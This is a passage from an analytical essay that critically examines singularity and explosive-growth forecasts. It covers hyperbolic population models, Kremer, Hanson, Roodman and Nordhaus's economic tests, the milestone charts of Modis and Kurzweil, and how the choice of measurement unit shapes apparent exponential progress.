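The date of 2030 is close to von Foerster's, but the rest of the result undermines the claim about Charlemagne. The curve that fits the data before 1700 becomes infinite only in 3130. A ruler who extrapolated it would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because nothing in that data showed that growth was about to speed up. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. But two quantities can rise together for three centuries without being related in the way he suggests.

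For the years after 2000, Yakovenko replaced the distance to the singularity, 2030 − t, with the square root of (2030 − t)² + 32². This expression never reaches zero, so the predicted population stays finite. It peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

This forecast already looks wrong. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is above the peak predicted for 2030. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. But even the World Bank figure was 8.06 billion in 2023, and would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025 if growth continued at 70 million a year. His formula also implies growth of 0.4 per cent a year in 2026, about half the actual rate. The predicted fall after 2030 comes from the symmetry of his formula, not from data. Other forecasts of a steep decline also need strong assumptions. Gizmodo's *The Global Population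 Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* describes a model in which the population halves by around 2064, but only if the number of people the Earth can sustain suddenly drops to about 2 billion.

### More people, more ideas

Coalitions against nature are a vague mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered a more definite one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology, *A*, is then proportional to the population, *P*. Kremer also followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that people multiply until income per person falls back to subsistence. With a fixed amount of land,

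output = AP^α

income per person = AP^(α−1) = subsistence

growth rate of A = gP

where α is below 1 because additional workers have to share the same land, and *g* is a constant. The second line makes *P* proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5, doubling technology supports four times as many people, and population grows twice as fast as technology. The growth rate of *P* is therefore proportional to *P* itself, which gives hyperbolic growth. Von Hoerner's formula has the same property, with a growth rate that rises by half a percentage point for every billion people.

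The model may also explain why the acceleration stopped. Once technology advanced faster than the population could grow, incomes rose above subsistence, and richer parents chose to have fewer children. A larger population still produced more ideas, but those ideas no longer led to more population growth. Kremer included this change in a fuller version of the model.

Kremer's most original evidence came from geography. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, and Tasmania had the simplest tools. His model predicts this order if the larger regions started with more people. This evidence doesn't depend on estimates of the ancient world population, but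 it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

The rest of the evidence does depend on those estimates. Published figures range from about 170 to 300 million for the year 1 and from about 250 to 310 million for the year 1000, so the population could have grown by more than 80 per cent over that millennium or shrunk by about 15 per cent. Kremer's test compares growth rates calculated from the differences between such figures. For the earliest dates, scholars multiply an assumed density of hunter-gatherers by the area they could live in, so their estimates already depend on a theory of how technology limits population. A model based on a similar theory can be expected to fit them. The 1960 formula gives 95 million for the year 1, well below the modern range.

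Diminishing returns to research are a separate difficulty. The population is now almost three times as large as in 1960, so technology should be advancing almost three times as fast, but productivity growth in rich countries has slowed. Adding the factor A^(−β) from the idea production function changes the exponent in the population equation from 2 to

2 − β(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, β = 1 still gives an exponent of 1.5 and a singularity. But β = 3, the estimate for the modern US economy, gives an exponent of 0.5, and population growth would have slowed over the centuries. It accelerated instead, so either ideas were much easier to find in the past, or the number of inventors did not drive the acceleration.

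### Separate eras or one random curve

Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the history of world output as a series of eras, each with its own roughly constant growth rate, rather than as a single accelerating curve. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth accelerated only in the transitions, when a new way of life began within the old economy and outgrew it.

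If another transition followed the same pattern, the doubling time would fall by a factor of 60 to 280, to between three weeks and three months. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each earlier era, and the industrial economy has now grown by about as much. Hanson therefore saw a case for expecting a new era within a century, but a weak one, because it extrapolates from only two transitions. His model does not include a cause for the next transition, although he has suggested machine intelligence.

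David Roodman (2020) returned to the single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate of world output tends to rise as output grows, while shocks such as wars, plagues and lucky inventions constantly push it up or down. Fitting the model to estimates since 10,000 BCE, he found that the growth rate rises roughly as the 0.55th power of output, so each doubling takes about 32 per cent less time than the one before. In half of the simulated futures, output became infinite by 2047. Roodman did not believe this would literally happen, but took it as a sign that the economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests.

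That steady growth is a problem for the model. Without shocks, output on a curve that diverges 28 years after 2019 would first double in about nine years, and would have grown by almost 70 per cent by 2026. It has actually grown by between a fifth and a quarter. World growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, and while bad luck could explain one slow decade, independent shocks should not nearly all push in the same direction for sixty years.

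Kremer, Hanson and Roodman agree fairly well about the past and disagree about almost everything else:

| Account | Growth since the 1960s | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | slowed because people have fewer children | no acceleration, unless something other than population growth multiplies the number of inventors |
| Hanson | normal for the industrial era | steady growth, then a sudden jump to a much shorter doubling time |
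| Roodman | a long run of bad luck | renewed acceleration, with 2047 as the middle estimate for infinity |

All three can fit the record because it contains little information about the disputed part. For years before about 1800, economists estimate world output mostly by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence, so the output series largely repeats the population series, with the same uncertainty. The data points are also centuries apart, and a series of exponentials, each faster than the last, looks like a hyperbola when only a few points fall within each transition. A random curve can look like either. The Industrial Revolution is the only acceleration that happened while people kept usable statistics, and one case can't show whether accelerations come in steps.

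Kremer's account seems the most useful of the three, despite its trouble with diminishing returns, because it identifies the link that broke, in which more ideas led to more inventors. That link would return if AI systems can do the work of researchers and a richer economy can build more of them. The long record would then be relevant as an example of what such a feedback loop can do, but it couldn't be used to predict a date, because the new loop would have its own speed and returns.

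### Tests for an approaching explosion

Recent statistics might settle the question if the distant past cannot. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what signs an economy would show as it approached explosive growth and checked whether the United States showed them.

In his model, the economy makes a single product from labour and capital, where capital means computers and everything else that carries information technology. The workforce is constant or grows slowly. Innovation raises the productivity of capital at a steady rate, 10 per cent a year in his example, and the economy saves a constant share of its output. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth falls towards the growth rate of the workforce. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

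With an elasticity above 1, capital's share of income gradually approaches 100 per cent, and the economy comes to resemble the Type I example of Aghion and colleagues, in which machines make all the goods. The growth rate then rises by 10 per cent a year, doubling every seven years, but output never becomes infinite. Nordhaus sets his threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

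His worked example has an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant workforce, and growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are also growing by 200 per cent a year, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous output. Growth takes this long to surge because the shift to capital is slow, with the ratio of capital's share to labour's rising only as the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from 40 to 80 per cent, this ratio has to rise sixfold, so effective capital has to grow by a factor of 6^5, or about 7,800. With an elasticity of 2, a factor of 36 would be enough, while an elasticity of 1.05 would require a factor of about 2 × 10^16.

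Nordhaus also tested whether consumer spending is escaping Baumol's cost disease. Data on 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 showed that goods with fast-falling prices took a slightly shrinking share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production:

| Sign of an approaching explosion | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | close to 1, too uncertain to tell which side | ambiguous |
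| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | ratio slowly falling since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | growing, especially software and other intellectual property | positive |
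| Hidden gains from computers appearing in other industries | no broad acceleration up to 2014 | negative |

The last test addresses the objection that statisticians fail to measure digital progress. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should have unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no such gains on a broad scale. For the two tests with positive results, he extrapolated the trends to 80 per cent, the level at which growth in his example passes 20 per cent a year. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

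The ambiguous test matters most, because an elasticity of 0.95 leads to stagnation, one of 1.25 leads to explosive growth, and the evidence is consistent with both. Estimates from before 2015 would also be a poor guide if AI changes which work needs people.

### The same tests in late 2026

Productivity figures still show no sign of runaway growth. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. This is well above the rate of the 2010s but close to the average since the Second World War, and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Part of that growth came from spending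 on AI data centres, which raises output whether or not the computers later make anyone more productive.

Labour's share now gives a more positive result than it did when Nordhaus measured it. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The remaining 50.4 per cent includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. Even if all of it were income from capital, capital's share would not reach 80 per cent until about 2090 at the pace Nordhaus measured.

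It is also unclear whether information technology is causing the shift. In Nordhaus's example, innovation alone raises a capital share of 40 per cent by about half a percentage point a year, which matches what he observed after 2000. But the same innovation would raise output per worker by at least 4 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate. A rising capital share without faster productivity growth fits other explanations at least as well, such as rising house rents or companies with more power to set prices.

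More generally, tests like these may detect an acceleration only after it has begun, because productivity growth is noisy. If growth varies randomly by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, comparing one five-year average with the next cannot reliably reveal a rise of one point, because chance alone produces differences of that size. A jump from 5 to 10 per cent would be obvious, but in the late stage of Nordhaus's example, growth would pass 20 per cent only seven years after that.

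In other models, there is even less warning. In Moravec's mixed model, the computers' contribution is barely noticeable until shortly before the singularity. In Hanson's, growth is steady until a new era begins, and the new economy is too small to affect world totals until its last few doublings. If those doublings take a month each, a sector with 1 per cent of output would overtake the rest of the economy in about seven months. Statistical agencies publish output figures once a quarter and revise them for years.

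The tests are still useful despite this objection, because anyone who says that an economic explosion is already under way has to explain the productivity figures. But a negative result is weak evidence about the following decade, and the quantities that would change earlier, such as the share of research that AI does without people, do not appear in the national accounts.

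## Counting inventions and historical milestones

Population and output are at best indirect measures of technological progress. A more direct approach is to list history's turning points and measure the time between them. The best-known chart of accelerating change uses such a list, which runs from the early universe to the internet. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

### Where the milestones came from

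The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the list in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by combining 13 lists containing 302 dates. These included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar (which compresses the history of the universe into one year), timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a private list from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Only Boyer and Modis, who wrote the thirteenth list himself, had set out to name the 25 most significant events. Boyer gave no dates, so Modis supplied them. Modis also dropped Boyer's last two events, which were predictions that people would devastate the environment and that people would disappear.

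Most of the lists covered only one stretch of the past, such as the evolution of animals. Modis found that only one of the other twelve lists, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century, which was one reason he added his own. He wrote it after reading the others, so it was not independent of them. Modis alone therefore chose most of the recent events, which matter most to any forecast. When Kurzweil reused the data in 2005, he cited 15 independent sources. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected that one of the 15 was an average of 13 others.

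To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time periods that grew longer the further back they lay, and chose the periods so that each contained one cluster of events. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity that a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. If every milestone has importance *I*, one that precedes a gap of ΔT adds complexity of

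ΔC = I/ΔT

Complexity in this sense is only the reciprocal of the time between one milestone and the next. Modis therefore never had to measure how complex anything was, but he could not calculate the internet's contribution until the next milestone occurred.

Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line because the gap after each milestone is about half the milestone's age.

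### The argument over extending the line

One version of Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that a chart with two logarithmic axes can show that something accelerated in the past, but that nobody can validly extend it. A logarithmic axis of time before the present never reaches zero, so it cannot show the future, and a forecast needs a linear time axis. He is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only to the present. If the pattern had held, there would have been a rush of major inventions between 1975 and 2005, and Kurzweil did not name any.

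Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used an ordinary time axis, as Kurzweil had recommended. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years became 0.02 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that best fitted the rates. It was a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where *t* is the year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls this trend exponential, although an exponential has no such date.

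Korotayev got almost the same curve, with a date of 2027, from a second list, which the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow from entirely different sources. Korotayev takes the dates from both lists as a sign that acceleration is giving way to deceleration, and he does not expect an explosion at either. His reason is that von Foerster's population curve has a similar form and nearly the same date, and population growth slowed decades before that date.

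The word "exponential" is misleading in Modis's work too. He fitted an exponential to his milestones, but against each milestone's number instead of its year. On this curve, each gap between milestones is 47 per cent as long as the one before. After the internet, which he dates to 1995, the gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on. These add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020. Modis preferred a logistic curve, which fitted slightly better and avoided this absurd result. On the logistic curve, the gaps had already stopped shrinking, and the next milestone would come 38 years after the internet, in 2033.

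### Whether AI counts, and who decides

Twenty years later, in an update also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two curves with events. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis raised the number of missing milestones to five, the last due in 2021, and concluded that his logistic forecast still held.

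Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since added a milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable to the internet. The 28-year gap between the two is twice as long as the exponential predicted and about a quarter shorter than the logistic predicted, so the logistic did better. But the new milestone also weakens the evidence for a slowdown, because this gap is the shortest on the list, and the previous two were about 46 years each. The peak of the fitted curve has moved from about 1990 to somewhere between the internet and AI. This fits Sandberg and colleagues' finding that the midpoint of growth tends to be placed close to the present. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, expects the next milestone around 2050.

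Modis decides which events count as milestones, with some help. For the 2025 version, he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but he names only two who suggested additions. ChatGPT produced one of his four main lists, which he checked and edited. When someone had earlier suggested including Facebook, he asked whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years, but his 2026 table puts social media in the same milestone as AI.

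Korotayev's hyperbola is just as hard to check. It predicts milestones after the internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Deep learning, mRNA vaccines, chatbots and AI systems that do research could fill those dates, but a stricter judge would count the three AI developments as one milestone and reject the vaccines. The definition of a milestone is too loose to settle which count is right.

### Three events for every factor of ten

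The straight line may also reflect how people remember the past. Suppose that someone making a list keeps the same number of events, *m*, for every factor of ten in age. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, each is 10^(−1/m) times as old as the one before it. The gap after an event of age *a* is then

gap = a(1 − 10^(−1/m))

which is a constant share of the event's age. For m = 3, it is 54 per cent. On two logarithmic axes, such gaps form a perfectly straight line. They also shrink to zero at age zero, so the line ends at whatever date the list was made.

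Korotayev reproduces the list of 27 events behind one of Kurzweil's charts. Counting back from the year 2000, it contains:

| Age in years | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | origin of life, first multicellular life |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | Cambrian explosion, first mammals |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | first primates, first hominids |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | split from chimpanzees, first stone tools |
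| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | *Homo sapiens*, use of fire |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | rock art, agriculture |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | writing, democracy, the number zero |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | printing, the steam engine |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, as one event |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | the internet and the human genome, as one event |

The remaining event, the origin of the Milky Way, is dated at exactly 10 billion years ago. Apart from the last century, each tenfold range of ages contains two to four events. Modis's way of merging the lists encouraged this pattern, because he assigned one milestone to each of his lengthening time periods. He had noticed a similar fault in Sagan, who seemed to be filling the divisions of his calendar one by one. The lists show much the same pattern before merging, but the people who compiled them also knew more about recent times.

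The shape of the curve hardly depends on the dates or order of individual milestones. In the older list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. Modis's 2026 table reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000, but the early part of his curve is still exponential.

The hyperbola explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, which impresses Korotayev, but almost any steady trend would fit well because the longest gap on the list is more than a hundred million times the shortest. If someone divided each factor of ten into thirds and placed one event at random in each, the same kind of fit would typically still explain more than 99 per cent of the variation.

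The divergence date of 2029 also depends on only the last few gaps between events, because adding 29 years to an age of 1,440 years makes almost no difference. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the gap after the Industrial Revolution implies 2032, the gap after 1900 implies 2003 and the gap after 1950 implies 2042. Panov calculated a date of 2004 from the same list Korotayev used to get 2027.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones, with gaps that keep halving and converge on 2040, but he also questioned it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he suggests that history books may give the period from two to four lifetimes ago as much space as the period from four to eight. He writes that a historian in 1525 might have noted printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that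 history would converge around 1540. He also acknowledges a personal interest in the 2040 date, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like to live to see it.

Kelly makes a stronger claim in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, saying that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the word refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. His answer defends the name without defending the chart. But the singularity stays close to the present, as Kelly claims, only if each generation picks its own events. If Franklin's contemporaries had chosen the events that Modis chose, the gaps between events would have pointed to a date long after 1800.

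Comparing lists from different centuries would test this. The lists should converge on roughly the same date if the acceleration is real, but each should converge soon after its own time if memory creates it. Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, and none of the writers in this dispute appears to have tried the test on real historical lists. Some acceleration surely did happen, since stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, but the chart would look much the same if it hadn't.

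Modis replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. His reply is a fair answer about forgetting, but it doesn't address the opposite error of overrating whatever is new. Six events are also a weak basis for a forecast that reaches to 2050.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins used even fewer. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), he described five great changes in how people understood the universe and fitted an equation to their dates. It put the next three changes in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with a limit in 2053. The time left before the limit falls from 32 years to 8 and then 2, so these dates follow the rule

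date of step n = 2053 − 32/4^(n−5)

where the step in 2021 is number 5. A rule of this form has three adjustable constants (the limit, the ratio and the scale), so five points have little chance to contradict it. The editorial *May Day Magic* accepts Hawkins's idea that human minds developed in phases, but leaves open whether his dates are right. The equation has nothing else to go on.

### Counting papers and patents

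Counting papers or patents avoids the need to judge which events matter. Both counts grew roughly exponentially during the twentieth century. *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), by the AI researcher François Chollet, attributes this to growth in the number of scientists, which doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then rose about tenfold every 50 years. The average scientist probably writes papers at about the same rate as before, so the number of papers mostly reflects the number of scientists. Chollet says the same about patents. On this view, both counts measure inputs to progress, like the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

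Dividing the number of inventions by population can turn growth into decline. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin singles out a 2005 debate between Modis and the physicist Jonathan Huebner over whether innovation was falling worldwide. Huebner took more than 7,000 innovations from a published chronology, divided them by world population and found a peak in 1873. By his count, US patents per person peaked in 1915. But if inventions arrive at a steady pace while the population doubles, Huebner's measure halves even though technology advances as fast as before. His figures measure how productive people are better than they measure how fast technology changes. The chronology also depends on its editors' choices, like any list of milestones.

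### Exponential effort and linear progress

Chollet argues that scientific results have grown only linearly while the inputs to research have grown exponentially. He judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Computers became about a million times faster after 1960, but he thinks algorithms became only a few times better. He attributes this to diminishing returns to research, which extra researchers and better tools roughly offset.

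To support this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and take the best combination of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

A square root fits this decline much better than the exponential Chollet describes. An exponential that falls from 801 to 310 would fall to 120 at the next step. If the total impact of *n* researchers is 801√n, the second adds 332 and the third 255. Calculating the expected results directly from his assumptions gives the same rule, at least until researchers have collected about two-thirds of the available impact.

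This changes the conclusion. Suppose that the total number of people who have ever worked in a field doubles every 15 years:

| Impact of the *n*th researcher | Total impact | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/√n, as in the simulation | proportional to √n | exponential, doubling every 30 years |
| falls as 1/n | roughly proportional to log n | linear |
| falls by a constant percentage | approaches a ceiling | soon levels off |

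Chollet's simulated field would therefore progress exponentially, at half the growth rate of its inputs, until it began to run out of discoveries. Progress would be linear only if returns diminished faster, as 1/n.

He makes a similar argument about an AI that improves itself. He assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the last, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its progress stalls, unless people supply exponentially growing computing power. The square-root rule gives a milder result. Let *E* be all the research effort so far and *K* the AI's knowledge. If the AI works at a speed proportional to its knowledge, then

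K = c√E

dE/dt = vK

where *c* and *v* are constants. Together these give dK/dt = c²v/2, which does not change as *K* grows. On fixed hardware, the AI would neither stall nor explode, and its knowledge would grow linearly for as long as the rule held.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already proposed a law with the returns that Chollet needs. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he argued that the number of first-rate discoveries, *F*, rises with the logarithm of the total resources, *R*, that people have spent on science:

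F = a log R

where *a* is a constant. If resources grow exponentially, so that R = e^(gt), then F = agt, and first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace. If annual spending stays constant instead, *R* rises only in proportion to time, and such discoveries become steadily rarer.

Rescher expected routine findings to rise in proportion to resources, important ones roughly as the square root of resources, and only first-rate ones as the logarithm. Ten times the resources would then produce ten times as many routine findings, about three times as many important ones, and a fixed number of additional first-rate ones. The number of papers can therefore grow exponentially while the number of first-rate findings grows linearly.

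Testing the law requires someone to decide which discoveries are first-rate, so the result again depends on selection. A judge who names the same number of great discoveries for every decade will find linear progress, while one who names the same number for each tenfold increase in age will find a hyperbola.

Chollet later added a note to his essay citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and found no large rise in importance over time, despite enormous growth in research. This is evidence that the best individual discoveries are not becoming exponentially more important. But the Nobel committees award roughly the same number of prizes every year, so the comparison could not detect a rise in the number of discoveries good enough to win one.

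Kurzweil has evidence against Chollet's view of algorithms. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he quotes an estimate by the mathematician Martin Grötschel for a production-planning problem. It would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but only about a minute by 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times quicker, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 or so times quicker. One problem may not be typical, but this is much more than "a few times better". Grötschel was measuring running time, while Chollet was judging how much researchers had learned, so both could be right.

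## How the choice of unit makes progress look exponential

Whether progress looks linear, exponential or faster often depends on the unit used to measure it. For example, the same fifteen years of work on algorithms could be described as a 43,000-fold improvement in running time or as a modest gain in understanding.

### Ranks, differences and ratios

Some scales only rank things. Finishing places in a race show the order but not the gaps, so second place may have come an hour after first and a second before third. On other scales, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. The change from 10 to 20 °C is the same size as the change from 20 to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The ratio depends on the scale, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful only if zero means none of the quantity, as with length or money.

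| Scale | Example | Changes of unit that do no harm | What one can say about growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal (ranks) | places in a race | any that keep the order | "it rose" |
| Interval (ranks and differences) | degrees Celsius | moving the zero, changing the size of the unit | "it rose linearly", "it rose faster than before" |
| Ratio (ranks, differences and ratios) | metres, dollars | changing the size of the unit | "it doubled", "it grew exponentially" |

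"Twice as advanced", percentage growth rates and doubling times make sense only on a scale with a natural zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used at Anthropic, doesn't have one. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Scores were then around 140, so this could be described as growth of 10 per cent a year. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be growth of 35 per cent a year. METR's finding that Anthropic's score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't depend on where zero is, but it is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

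### Any rising series can become an exponential

Suppose that a company releases one AI system a year, that each is better than the last, and that nobody knows anything else about them. All three sets of labels in this table fit the facts:

| Year | Linear label | Exponential label | Hyperbolic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 60 |
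| 6 | 6 | 64 | infinite |

Any steadily rising series can be made exponential by changing its unit. Let t(s) be the date at which the series reached the level *s*. Labelling each level with t(s) makes the series linear, labelling it with 2^t(s) makes the series double every year, and labelling it with 1/(T − t(s)) makes the series diverge at *T*, which can be any later date. Finding a unit in which progress is exponential therefore proves nothing unless there is a reason to prefer that unit that doesn't come from the dates themselves. Modis's measure of complexity doesn't meet this condition, because it is the reciprocal of the time between milestones and so is calculated from the dates.

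### Chess ratings and test scores

In practice, people choose between units that all have some justification. Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn the difference *D* between two players' ratings into the odds that one beats the other:

odds = 10^(D/400)

If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year on an opponent who never improves, its odds against that opponent multiply by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, every year. The odds are the program's expected score divided by the opponent's, with a draw worth half a point to each.

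| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds | Share of the points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 99.999% |

The program's Elo rating rises linearly and its odds rise exponentially, while its share of the game points levels off. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player who is twice as strong has odds of two to one. He objects to papers that contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only linearly". The same objection applies to the Princeton CITP argument that exponentially growing inputs have brought only linear gains in chess. If each doubling of the inputs adds 50 Elo points, the odds rise as roughly the 0.42 power of the inputs, so returns still diminish, but much less sharply than they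 would if the odds rose logarithmically.

However, the odds are not obviously the better unit. Confirming odds of 100,000 to one would take hundreds of thousands of games. Such figures instead come from multiplying the odds along a chain of players of intermediate strength, which assumes that the formula holds across the whole range.

Test scores raise the same problem. A system that improves from 90 to 99 per cent has gained nine percentage points, but it has also cut its errors tenfold. If it cuts them tenfold again the next year, to reach 99.9 per cent, progress has slowed when measured in points but kept the same pace when measured in errors. The more useful measure depends on what people want from the system. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 0.003 per cent chance of finishing it. That chance rises to 37 per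 cent at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and to 90 per cent at 99.9. Someone who only wants help with single questions would hardly notice the second improvement.

Ord argues that measures of intelligence have this defect too. People already disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for example, defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than skill itself. But even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. The same progress could have increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

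The economic models of AI research mostly avoid the difficulty by measuring software efficiency, which is on a ratio scale. But Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. They can't show how much more capable each AI researcher becomes.

### What survives a change of unit

A finite-time singularity survives more changes of unit than exponential growth does. Let *A* be one measure of ability and *B* = *g*(*A*) another, where *g* always rises, is finite for every finite *A* and has no upper limit. Squares, exponentials and (for *A* above 1) logarithms all qualify. Then *B* becomes infinite at a date *T* if and only if *A* does. To see why, suppose that *A* passes every finite level before *T*. For any level *b*, there is some *a* with *g*(*a*) greater than *b*. Since *A* passes *a* before *T*, *B* passes *b* before *T*. Conversely, if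 *A* stays below a ceiling *a* until *T*, then *B* stays below *g*(*a*).

The blow-up integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. A small gain in *A* takes the same time as the matching gain in *B*, so the total is the same in both units.

"Exponential" does not survive. If *A* is e^t, its logarithm grows linearly and e^A grows as a double exponential. The exponent *r* in the power-law equation also changes with the unit. If dA/dt = kA^r and B = A^p, where *p* is positive, then *B* follows a power law with the exponent

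1 + (r − 1)/p

Measuring *A*^*p* instead of *A* changes a growth exponent of 2 to 1.1 when *p* is 10, and to 11 when *p* is 0.1. Raising *A* to a power keeps the exponent on the same side of 1, but other changes of unit may not. For example, if dA/dt = √A, *A* grows only as the square of time, while e^A grows roughly as exp(t²/4), which is faster than any exponential. Neither quantity ever becomes infinite. Ord counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for explosive growth, but this seems weak evidence unless there is an independent reason to choose that unit.

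A change of unit can also make a real singularity hard to notice. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years. It reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years, while its base-10 logarithm reaches only 1, 2 and 3. The logarithm also becomes infinite after ten years, but a week earlier it is only about 2.7.

If the new unit has an upper limit, the singularity can disappear. Ord imagines a measure that goes to infinity in one domain of intelligence while a broader measure, covering many domains, stays finite. The singularity would then mark the date when that one domain's problems were effectively solved. He suggests computing efficiency could be the narrower measure, since it isn't clear that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose results are hard to score.

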